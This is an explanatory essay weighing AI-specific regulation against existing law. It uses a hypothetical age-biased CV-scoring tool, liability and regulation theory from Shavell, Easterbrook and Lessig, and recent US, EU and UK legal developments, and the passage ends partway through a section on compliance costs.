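# AI-Specific Regulation or Existing Law: The Arguments and the Evidence

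## What the dispute is about

Governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own laws. The European Union has written binding rules that apply to a system because it is AI. AI-specific regulation includes both these rules and rules for automated decisions. The United Kingdom has mostly relied on existing law, meaning the general law of discrimination, privacy, consumer protection, contract and injury, which applies whatever technology a firm uses. Governments that rely on existing law tend to add guidance and voluntary standards but few new binding duties, a policy usually called a light-touch approach.

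The United States uses both AI-specific regulation and existing law. It has no comprehensive federal AI law, as WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* notes, and most state rules deal with particular areas. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislatures considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Curl and Rozenshtein object to the label "AI legislation" because it covers very different laws. The press, for example, used "landmark AI legislation" for both a Colorado law on biased automated decisions and a California law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They sort the harms that concern legislators into six groups: false content, biased decisions, loss of privacy, job losses and inequality, security threats, and psychological harm. A general claim about "AI law" can easily hold for some of these groups but not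 others.

Biased decisions are one example. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores CVs and passes the top tenth to a recruiter. The firm trained it on the CVs of people its customers had hired, most of them under 40. Nobody programmed the tool to consider age, and it never receives a date of birth, but it does receive graduation years and gives low scores to CVs with early ones. A 58-year-old bookkeeper applies to a retail chain that uses the tool and is rejected within the hour. In AI policy, the software firm is called the developer because it builds the system, and the retail chain is called the deployer because it uses the system on people.

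The bookkeeper is invented, but Derek Mobley made a similar complaint in a real lawsuit. In 2023 he sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

### Five ways to deal with the CV tool

Governments have more options than passing an AI law or not passing one. In *Governing AI*, a UNESCO brief for legislators, Gutiérrez (2026) describes nine approaches, ranging from light ones such as statements of principle to strict ones such as liability backed by fines. Laws often combine several of them. Five options cover most of what governments have done about tools like the one in the example.

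**One option is to apply existing law as it stands.** In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act already forbids employers to discriminate against people aged 40 or over, whether a manager or a program does the sorting. The retail chain doesn't have to file a form or run a test before it starts using the tool. The bookkeeper has to suspect that age was the reason, find evidence, and then sue or complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Lawyers call this ex post liability, meaning legal responsibility that arises after a harm or violation has occurred. The process can be slow. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that in May 2025 a court provisionally let applicants pursue the age claim against Workday together, that the group now exceeds 15,000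 people, and that Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break it up. The hearing on that request will be in March 2027, about four years after Mobley first sued.

Regulators can **explain existing law through guidance**. Guidance is a form of soft law, which also includes principles, codes and technical standards. Courts do not enforce any of these directly. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, offers as a model a notice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. The notice created no new obligations and referred firms that use AI to the rules they already had to follow. Mills notes that the EEOC has made a similar statement about hiring, saying that discrimination law applies fully to algorithmic decisions. A personnel department might respond by testing the CV tool for age bias, but it can ignore the statement without breaking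 any rule as long as the tool does not discriminate.

Legislators can amend existing law, as Connecticut did with its employment discrimination statute in 2026. Since 1 October, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by blaming an automated tool, though a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. The employer owes the same duty to the same people as before, and is still held responsible after the event. The act that made this change also creates new duties to tell applicants about such tools. These duties begin in October 2027, and only the state attorney general can enforce them, according to the law firm Ogletree.

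**Add a narrow AI rule for one use.** According to the law firm HSF Kramer, New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use an AI tool in hiring or promotion, publish the results and notify applicants. This is an ex ante rule, meaning a duty that applies before or during a system's use, whether or not the system has harmed anyone. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. According to Mills, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. The duty applies without the bookkeeper having to prove anything. But the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity and leaves out age, so the retail chain could comply in full and keep rejecting older applicants.

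**Pass a horizontal AI law.** A horizontal law covers AI in all sectors, whereas sectoral rules cover one field such as medicine, finance or transport. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning mainly those in a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission counts a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, but exempts one that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The duties fall on both firms, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear:

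- The developer must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and design the tool so that a person can understand and override its output.
- The retail chain must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

National authorities enforce these duties, and Gutiérrez puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bookkeeper would have to wait for the duties to apply, because the EU has moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing businesses.

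These options can apply together. The AI Act leaves European data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in force, and a New York employer with a clean audit can still be sued for discrimination. The disagreement is over how much AI law to add to general law, and for which uses. Hardly anyone proposes to replace general law altogether.

A CV-scoring tool is also an easy case because it does one job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers first developed many of their regulatory tools for task-specific systems, with built-in assumptions that general-purpose AI may not fit. Suppose the retail chain drops the specialist software, pastes the CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking. The chatbot's maker may never have offered it for hiring. Under the AI Act, a firm that uses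 a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's obligations, so the retailer would have to meet duties written for software companies. Its position under discrimination law would hardly change, because it was already answerable for its hiring decisions.

### Before the harm or after it

The timing of a duty also determines who bears the burden first. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers bear the initial cost of ex ante rules and usually pass it on to customers, whereas under ex post liability the victim bears the initial loss and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. The bookkeeper's lost chance at an interview may be worth too little to interest a lawyer, even if the same tool has turned away thousands of others and the total loss is large.

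Prevention also has a weakness, because someone has to predict the harm. Rules written in advance for a technology with many uses can easily restrict harmless ones, while a system that responds to actual injuries can be adjusted in light of them. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is worth more where a harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy, and they expect any workable regime to combine prevention with responses to actual injuries. The two approaches also overlap. Tort law, which compensates people for injuries, operates after the event, but the prospect of paying damages gives the software firm a reason to test its product now.

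### Whether a rule names AI, and whether it is strict

People often treat "AI-specific" as another word for "strict" and "existing law" as another word for "lenient". The two questions are separate.

An AI-specific law can demand very little. Gutiérrez notes that an AI law made up only of principles imposes no specific obligations and attaches no legal consequences to ignoring it. A state can also weaken an AI law before it takes effect. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes how the state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law that drops this duty. The new law keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark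 AI Act With New Framework*. From January 2027, a bookkeeper in Colorado may learn that a tool was involved in a decision, and in some cases can ask a human to reconsider it. The AI law will not require anyone to make the tool fair, which leaves that to ordinary discrimination law.

General law can be severe. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database by scraping billions of images from the internet. Curl and Rozenshtein report that people sued under an Illinois statute on biometric information and the privacy laws of several other states, and that the case ended in a $50 million settlement. The Cato Institute, which favours general law, concedes that such law can over-regulate when an agency interprets its old rules too zealously or the rules fit the new technology badly. As a remedy, it suggests the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules so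 that a firm can test a product.

A general law can also become stricter or weaker without any change to its wording. American discrimination law allows some claims based on unequal results without proof of intent, under a doctrine called disparate impact. That doctrine matters a good deal for the CV tool, since nobody intended it to disfavour older people. Mills reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The bookkeeper can still sue, but help from the federal government has become less likely, even though no legislature voted on the change.

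### Who argues what

Free-market institutes make the fullest case for existing law. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "targeting errors", rules that prohibit useful applications while missing actual harms, and of compliance costs that keep small firms out of the market. It argues that technology-neutral statutes, which govern conduct and its effects without naming a technology, already address most AI harms. Industry groups tend to agree. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, has been mapping the federal, state and municipal laws that already govern AI products. Clearwater's *No new acronyms required* argues from a practising lawyer's perspective that the laws with real enforcement power are the privacy, civil-rights and consumer laws already in daily use, that they apply mostly to the deployer, and that companies should not mistake light-touch policy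 for "a free pass".

Civil-rights advocates accept much of that premise but draw a different conclusion. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers machines that score résumés. Burrows wants the government to enforce the Act, but considers it an incomplete answer and wants new laws from Congress as well. Privacy and consumer groups raise the question of who can sue. EPIC, a privacy organisation, points out that Colorado's new law exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decisions and gives individuals no right to take a company to court.

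State attorneys general enforce general consumer protection statutes, and in Colorado and Connecticut they alone enforce the new duties to disclose automated decisions. Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, would therefore reduce their powers. The proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws would have spared generally applicable statutes, as the Cato Institute reads them, so attorneys general would have lost only their newer powers. Safety advocates are mostly concerned with larger dangers than a biased CV tool. A right to sue is not much use after a catastrophe, and Curl and Rozenshtein quote Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, for whom the essential task of regulation is to "proactively prevent harms from unsafe architectures".

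### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Both camps can point to evidence, but often of different kinds that answer different questions. If the bookkeeper won in court, the judgment would prove that existing law can apply to a CV tool. It would reveal little about how many rejected applicants never found out that a tool had scored them, because court and enforcement records cover only the disputes that somebody brought. The histories of governments that chose one route or the other can show whether a law survived long enough to take effect and what lawmakers did when it caused problems, but those governments are few and differ in much besides their AI policy. Audits of AI laws already in force check whether firms comply and whether the agency in charge looks for violations. High compliance with New York's rule would not show whether applicants were considered more fairly.

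Questions about cause need a comparison. A natural experiment uses a sudden change that affects some people or firms and spares others. Economists often analyse one by difference-in-differences, which means measuring how the affected group changed over the period and subtracting the change in the unaffected group. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the rule that changed is seldom exactly the rule under debate. Randomised experiments avoid relying on that assumption by assigning people to conditions by chance. Researchers could give some recruiters biased scores and others fair ones, and see whether human review catches the difference, as the EU's oversight duty assumes it will. Such experiments can test one step of a policy, usually over a short period, but researchers cannot randomise a whole legal system. Cost forecasts and surveys are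 available soonest, often before a law applies to anyone. A forecast depends on its assumptions about how many firms a law will cover and how much work each must do. In surveys, executives report what they expect or say they will do, sometimes about a law they would like to stop.

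## Legal theory: does a new technology need its own law?

Lawyers had much the same dispute about the internet in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the field made no more sense than a "law of the horse". *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) argues that although courts hear many cases about horse sales, races and kicks, a student who read every kicking case still wouldn't understand tort law. Even a future horse trader, it argues, would do better to study property, torts and commercial transactions.

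Easterbrook's other reason was lawyers' ignorance of new technology. He thought their predictions about it were very likely to be false, and expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be out of date within five years. Lawyers hadn't even settled how copyright law should deal with the photocopier. His advice was mostly to do nothing, and after that to "keep doing what you have been doing".

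Easterbrook was less opposed to legislation than this advice suggests. He wanted lawmakers to clarify existing rights that networks had made unclear, and to create property rights in internet domain names. Because lawmakers make mistakes, he wanted them to choose rules that people could easily bargain around. Connecticut's 2026 amendment, which stops employers from blaming an automated tool for discrimination, fits these recommendations fairly well, but a long statute on AI in general does not.

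Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He pointed out that old rules often depend on physical facts that nobody wrote into them. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't tell, so the same law was much less effective online. Privacy had a similar problem. Shoppers would notice an employee following them with a notebook and could leave, but they wouldn't notice a website recording every click.

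Lessig argued more broadly that law is one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the way the world is built. Online, the architecture is software, which people can rewrite. So when a technology undermines a rule, lawmakers can change the rule or require a change in the software.

A recruiter who turns away everyone over 50 may say something revealing at an interview, or a colleague may notice. The CV tool rejected the bookkeeper within the hour, without any such clue. Age discrimination law still applies, but it relies on victims having some reason to suspect discrimination, and the tool has removed most of those reasons. A duty to tell applicants about the tool would restore a little of that basis for suspicion. Lessig's argument therefore supports specific repairs where a technology has removed something that an old rule depended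 on. It doesn't establish that AI as a whole needs its own body of law, and Lessig was careful not to argue for any particular regulation.

Easterbrook still has followers. Huddleston (2025), in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, applies Easterbrook's reasoning to AI and free speech, and would limit special laws to truly new questions or to cases where existing law stops people from using AI to express themselves. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and offers "a defense of doing less". He traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through magazines and elevators to chatbots. He argues that tort, contract, due process and criminal law can already deal with new technology, and that changes to them should be "rare, modest, and general".

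Dickinson's history is good evidence that lawmakers sometimes panic, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because many of his examples, such as novels, comic books and video games, are scares that now look silly. A fair count would also include cars, aircraft and medicines, for which governments wrote special rules that few people now want to abolish.

### Neutral rules and the problem of defining AI

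A more technical version of Easterbrook's argument is the principle of technology neutrality. Wang and colleagues use the EU's law on genetically modified crops to illustrate the risk of naming a technology in legislation. The public was worried about possible health risks, but the law targeted one method of altering plants, recombinant DNA technology. Crop developers then shifted towards mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The legal scholar Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovations" for such workarounds, which comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

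The same thing could happen with hiring. If a statute covered only tools that learn from data, the retail chain could replace its CV tool with a manager's points sheet that gives ten points to anyone who graduated after 2005. Older applicants would do just as badly, but the statute would no longer apply. If legislators responded by covering all automated processing, the statute would also apply to a spreadsheet that filters out applicants for delivery jobs who have no driving licence. A definition based on technique can easily be too narrow and too broad at the same time.

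Definitions based on how a system behaves have a different weakness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that autonomy here covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited control over the result. All three are matters of degree. That imprecision was acceptable for the taskforce because it was describing the law and created no duties. A statute with fines needs a clearer boundary, or firms won't know whether they have to comply.

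The EU chose a broad definition of AI. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) finds that it easily covers both chatbots and other kinds of AI, and calls it "future-proof" and, "quite surprisingly, technology neutral". A definition this broad doesn't identify which systems deserve heavy duties, so the AI Act relies mostly on its list of high-risk uses for that. The definition still matters, since the manager's points sheet might fall outside the Act, but it matters less when a system's duties depend mostly on what people use it for. An AI-specific law can therefore still follow much of the advice about neutrality.

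Existing law is often less technology-neutral than its defenders suggest, so a government that relies on it also relies on technical categories chosen by earlier legislators. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to Whittaker, a robot with faulty AI inside is a product under that Act, while the same AI sold purely as software probably isn't, because the Act covers "goods". *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a proposal on systems that infer what people think or feel, describes other laws that apply only to a specified biometric technique, or only to decisions made without any human involvement.

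### Are most AI harms already illegal?

In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm (2026) writes that "there is no AI exemption" from existing law. He says that civil-rights, fair-housing and fair-lending statutes apply to algorithmic hiring and lending, antitrust law forbids price-fixing by algorithm, fraud and identity-theft statutes cover cloned voices, and securities law covers companies that misrepresent their use of AI. He adds that courts can apply negligence law to developers and deployers.

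The UK taskforce has tested this claim most carefully. Its drafting team of barristers went through English law branch by branch, asking how each would apply to harm from AI. In their statement of July 2026, they found "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). They found no special difficulty with contract law either. Professionals can be liable for using AI carelessly, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

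The statement is expert opinion, and no court has to follow it. The taskforce exists to promote English law, and Whittaker, who summarises the statement favourably, belonged to the group that advised on it. The statement does not cover deliberate harm, data protection, intellectual property, competition law or the use of AI by public authorities. Whittaker adds that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so nobody yet knows how well the doctrines work with real evidence and legal costs.

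A law can also forbid a harm without providing a workable remedy for it. *Governing Mental-State Inference* suggests comparing existing law with a proposed AI law duty by duty, and adding only what is missing. The federal age discrimination statute already covers the CV tool, but doesn't require the retail chain to tell applicants about the tool. On this approach, a new ban on biased hiring software would be redundant, but a duty to give notice might not be.

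Chisholm's own standard for new legislation is similar. He wants lawmakers to name a specific danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to the gap. Much of the legal dispute is therefore about whether particular gaps exist.

### Four alleged gaps

**Opacity.** A person who sues for negligence has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. That is difficult if nobody can explain why an AI system produced a given output. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, raises the possibility of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and "no natural or legal person is liable" (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). Victims also can't easily trace harms to particular design choices when developers don't publish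 full information about how they manage risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The taskforce considers these difficulties no worse than those English courts already handle in other fields. It points to the doctrine of material contribution, which courts use in industrial disease cases. If several employers each carelessly exposed a worker to dust, he doesn't have to prove that any one exposure was decisive. It may be enough that each contributed to the damage.

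That doctrine would help a victim who can prove that several firms were careless but can't separate their effects. It wouldn't help much with proving carelessness, where opacity is the greatest obstacle. Shifting the burden of proof would be a more direct remedy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals under which courts would presume that an AI system was defective unless the developer or deployer proved otherwise. Legislators could do this by amending liability law, without creating a regulator or a licensing system. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive but later dropped it.

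**Responsibility may be divided.** One firm may build a model, another turn it into a product, a third deploy it, and an employee of the third misuse it. Each can blame the others. According to the taskforce, English law is fairly clear about the liability of some of them. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The maker of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it couldn't foresee. An employer can't be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires wrongdoing by another legal person. But some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, stay with an organisation whatever tools it uses.

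So the specialist firm that sold the CV tool would be in a weaker legal position than the maker of a chatbot into which the retailer pasted CVs. That seems fair, since the specialist knew what its product was for. But it could leave a gap when a flaw in a general-purpose model causes problems in thousands of products whose makers can't inspect the model. The taskforce expects greater autonomy to narrow this gap. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

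Some legal wrongs require a particular state of mind. Deceit, for example, requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Courts don't recognise a chatbot as having a state of mind, and its owner may never have seen the false statement it made. The law firm Wiggin notes in its summary of the Law Commission's paper that many legal claims depend on proof of knowledge.

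When intent is hard to prove, courts can often apply a related doctrine that doesn't require it. A company that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf can be liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not dishonesty. In American disparate impact claims, unequal results can be enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts look for fault in the system's design and consider how robust its safeguards were, what limits the developer set in training, and whether a human could intervene. A company's internal safety reports can show what it knew. This evidence helps to show carelessness, but it can't fully replace intent, so a gap remains for crimes that require a deliberate act.

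**Small and scattered harms.** Many people may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. The economist Steven Shavell gives an example in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Suppose that a harm is certain unless the injurer takes a precaution costing one hundredth as much, and that the harm is smaller than the cost of suing. Nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to take the precaution. For the CV tool, suppose each lost chance at an interview is worth $2,000, a lawsuit costs $20,000 and better testing costs $20 per applicant. The testing is well worth its cost, but the threat of a lawsuit won't bring it about.

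Group lawsuits are the usual reply, and the Workday case suggests they can be available. Public agencies can also sue on behalf of people who wouldn't sue on their own. Both kinds of lawsuit depend on someone noticing a pattern. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews scholarship that compares AI harms with harms to public health, which can stay latent for years. Courts generally have nothing to compensate until an injury appears.

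### Shavell's test for choosing between liability and regulation

Some of these gaps matter more than others, and the same gap can be serious for one use of AI and trivial for another. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) offers a way to weigh them. It compares liability after an accident with safety rules set in advance, and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

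*Who knows more about the risk?* Liability lets each firm choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when firms understand their activity better than officials do. AI developers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. But Shavell also credits liability with using what victims know about how they were harmed, and the rejected bookkeeper knows almost nothing about that. These differences in knowledge therefore favour liability for choosing precautions but count against it for discovering harm.

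Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent damage it couldn't pay for. Safety rules don't have this weakness, because an inspector can demand a precaution from a poor firm as easily as from a rich one.

*Will anyone sue?* If injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can in principle compensate by raising damages. Shavell's formula multiplies the harm by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. If one victim in ten wins compensation, each award should be ten times the harm. Larger awards also make it more likely that a firm can't pay, so this approach works best against wealthy defendants. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat injurers who never come to court and injurers who can't pay as separate problems.

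Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. But those costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

Under this test, the main concern with hiring software is that rejected applicants are unlikely to sue, and giving applicants notice is a cheap way to address this. Payment is less of a concern because many employers can afford the damages for a rejected applicant. With an AI system that could cause a disaster, the main concern is that the firm might have far too little money to compensate the victims, who would certainly sue.

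Shavell concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving everyday injuries to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best. These results come from theoretical models, which show which factors matter but don't measure them. They still undermine the idea that a government has to choose between liability and regulation.

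### When the firm cannot pay

Economists call a firm "judgment proof" when it can't pay the full damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much such a firm spends on precautions. Let *x* be that spending, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm that must pay for all the harm minimises the same total, so it spends the right amount. If its assets *y* are smaller than *h*, the most it can lose in court is *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)y* and spends too little.

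Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $1 million precaution would remove the risk.

- The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. For society, the precaution is worth ten times what it costs.
- The firm can lose only its $10 million, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $0.1 million. For the firm, the precaution costs ten times what it saves.

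The firm won't take the precaution even if the law is perfectly clear, the victims are certain to sue and the court makes no mistakes. Doubling the damages wouldn't change this, because the firm couldn't pay the original amount. The precaution would break even only if the firm's assets reached $100 million. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

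A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability it pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that negligence gives a poorly funded firm a stronger incentive, because proper care removes its liability. Suppose the $1 million precaution only halves the risk, to 0.5%, and the firm has $150 million. Under strict liability the precaution reduces the firm's expected liability by $0.75 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't take it, but under negligence it removes the full $1.5 million, so the firm does. In the original example the firm doesn't take the precaution under either rule.

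Voluntary insurance won't solve the problem. Fairly priced cover for the whole $1 billion would cost the first firm $10 million, everything it has, and 99% of that premium would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. If insurance is compulsory, an insurer that can check for the precaution will charge far less to firms that take it, which makes the $1 million worth spending. If the insurer can't observe how careful a firm is, cover may make the firm less careful. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also warns that either requirement can wrongly exclude firms with few assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), adds that liability law determines which harms this kind of insurance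 can address. Insurers have little reason to prevent harms for which nobody would be liable.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for some ex ante rules, but it applies only when the possible harm far exceeds the firm's assets. It does not support an AI rule for a wealthy employer whose software rejects a few thousand applicants.

### Critics who want AI firms kept under ordinary law

Most people who defend existing law want less regulation, but Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, defends it because she wants tighter control of AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she objects that the companies warn of catastrophic risks and then ask for special treatment: a regulator that deals only with AI, preemption of state laws, and immunity from the antitrust rules that stop competitors from colluding. She thinks granting these requests would replace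 laws that companies find hard to control with a regime they could shape.

Teachout blames habit as well as self-interest. For three decades, Section 230, an American statute that protects online platforms, blocked ordinary negligence and product liability claims against them, and many AI companies share investors and staff with those platforms. She sees the internet as a warning to lawmakers against accepting that a new technology needs its own rules. Easterbrook's slogan can therefore support stricter control if the proposed special rule is an exemption.

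Some proposals offer firms protection from ordinary law if they join a new scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims when users misuse their models. This protection is narrower than the immunity Teachout describes, because it leaves civil-rights, consumer protection and other statutory claims in place. The paper also discusses removing the protection for very large harms, such as incidents that cause more than $500 million in property damage.

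There is an economic case for such bargains. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) shows that when courts make errors, unpredictable lawsuits can discourage useful activity. A safety standard that partly or wholly replaces liability can then leave society better off. This result requires that the standard be based on decent information about which firms are risky, and that the activity benefit society more than it benefits the firm. If the companies write the standard, as Teachout fears, the first condition is unlikely to hold.

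Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, which also weakens Teachout's argument that investors won't fund products that carry high liability. The investors in the $10 million firm would keep the profits in the 99% of cases where nothing happens, and leave nearly all of the $1 billion loss to the victims. Teachout argues that securities law strengthens the deterrent by forcing a company to disclose such risks before it sells shares to the public, but disclosure would help these investors price their own risk, which is small.

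In addition to liability, Teachout wants stronger rights for individuals to sue, better protection for whistleblowers, and enforcement by state attorneys general so that no single captured agency can disable the system. She would also add new safety laws. Dickinson also fears that large technology companies will capture the rules written for them, but concludes that legislators should write fewer of them. Both think ordinary law should continue to apply to AI, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

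## Economic theory: timing, compliance costs and competition

Lawmakers who agree that existing law leaves a gap can still disagree about when to fill it. Technology tends to change faster than law, which policy analysts call the pacing problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that lawmakers should start early because political institutions move slowly and AI improves quickly. He points out that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

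Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, looks at the same gap and argues that legislators often do better to wait and see where problems arise. He thinks that if they write new rules for every innovation, they will probably get them wrong.

Waiting also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A retail chain could easily drop its CV tool in the first month, but after ten years it might have no recruiters left who know how to sort applications without it.

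Eguiluz and colleagues take their examples from medicine and aviation. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before the United States made rigorous clinical trials compulsory, which shows how much harm can happen before a law changes. Aviation fits the Collingridge dilemma less well, because governments kept tightening the rules long after air travel was established, and flying became far safer, though better engineering presumably helped too. In 1959 an airline passenger in the US or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the figure is now about 1 in 29 million. Collingridge didn't think the problem was hopeless, and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence.

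### What waiting is worth

Rinehart borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company with a real option can invest later but doesn't have to, and that flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. A legislature that holds off on passing a rule has a similar option.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real and the rule prevents $30 million in harm, and a 50% chance that the rule prevents nothing.

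- **Acting now** yields 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5.
- **Waiting to learn** means paying for the rule only if the danger is real. The gain is then 30 − 10 = 20, minus *h*, the part of the harm that happens in the meantime. On average, waiting yields 0.5 × (20 − *h*).

If no harm happens in the meantime, waiting yields 10, twice as much as acting, because lawmakers never pass a useless rule. The two choices are equal if *h* is 10, so waiting is better only if *h* is below 10.

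Existing law reduces *h* in this calculation. Rinehart argues that courts and agencies already deal with algorithmic discrimination under consumer protection and civil-rights law, so a legislature that waits doesn't leave people unprotected. This argument supports waiting, but less strongly if victims rarely discover that they were discriminated against.

Hidden harm also undermines a more basic assumption in the example, that lawmakers find out whether the danger is real. If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble later with some of the harm already done, so waiting can never be better than acting. Rejected applicants like the bookkeeper produce little evidence, so a legislature would learn very little about CV tools from ten more years without complaints. An inexpensive duty to notify applicants or report incidents could help lawmakers learn more while they wait.

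Some harms happen all at once and can't be undone. In the example, *h* would then be the full 30, and only the disaster itself would show that the rule was needed. Waiting would be worth 0, because there would be no harm left to prevent, while acting now would still be worth 5.

Rules can also be hard to undo, which favours waiting. The example treats the 10 as lost once lawmakers act. If they could instead repeal an unnecessary rule early and save 6 of the 10, acting now would yield 8, and waiting would be better only if *h* were below 4. Early AI laws are not always permanent: Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. But both changes came before most firms had to comply, and repeal may be harder once auditors and compliance departments depend on a law for work.

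Lawmakers can write an end date into a statute to keep their options open. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal proposal that would override state laws for only three years.

The case for waiting would look weak if AI harms had grown unnoticed for years, or if legislatures saw clear harm and still did nothing. A series of early AI laws aimed at dangers that never appeared would count against acting early.

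### Why compliance costs weigh more on small firms

Some compliance costs stay the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a law requires testing, documents and legal advice that cost $200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that sells $2 million of software, but 0.01% for one that sells $2 billion. The small firm has to raise its prices by more than its rival, accept lower profits or leave the market, and some founders will never enter it.

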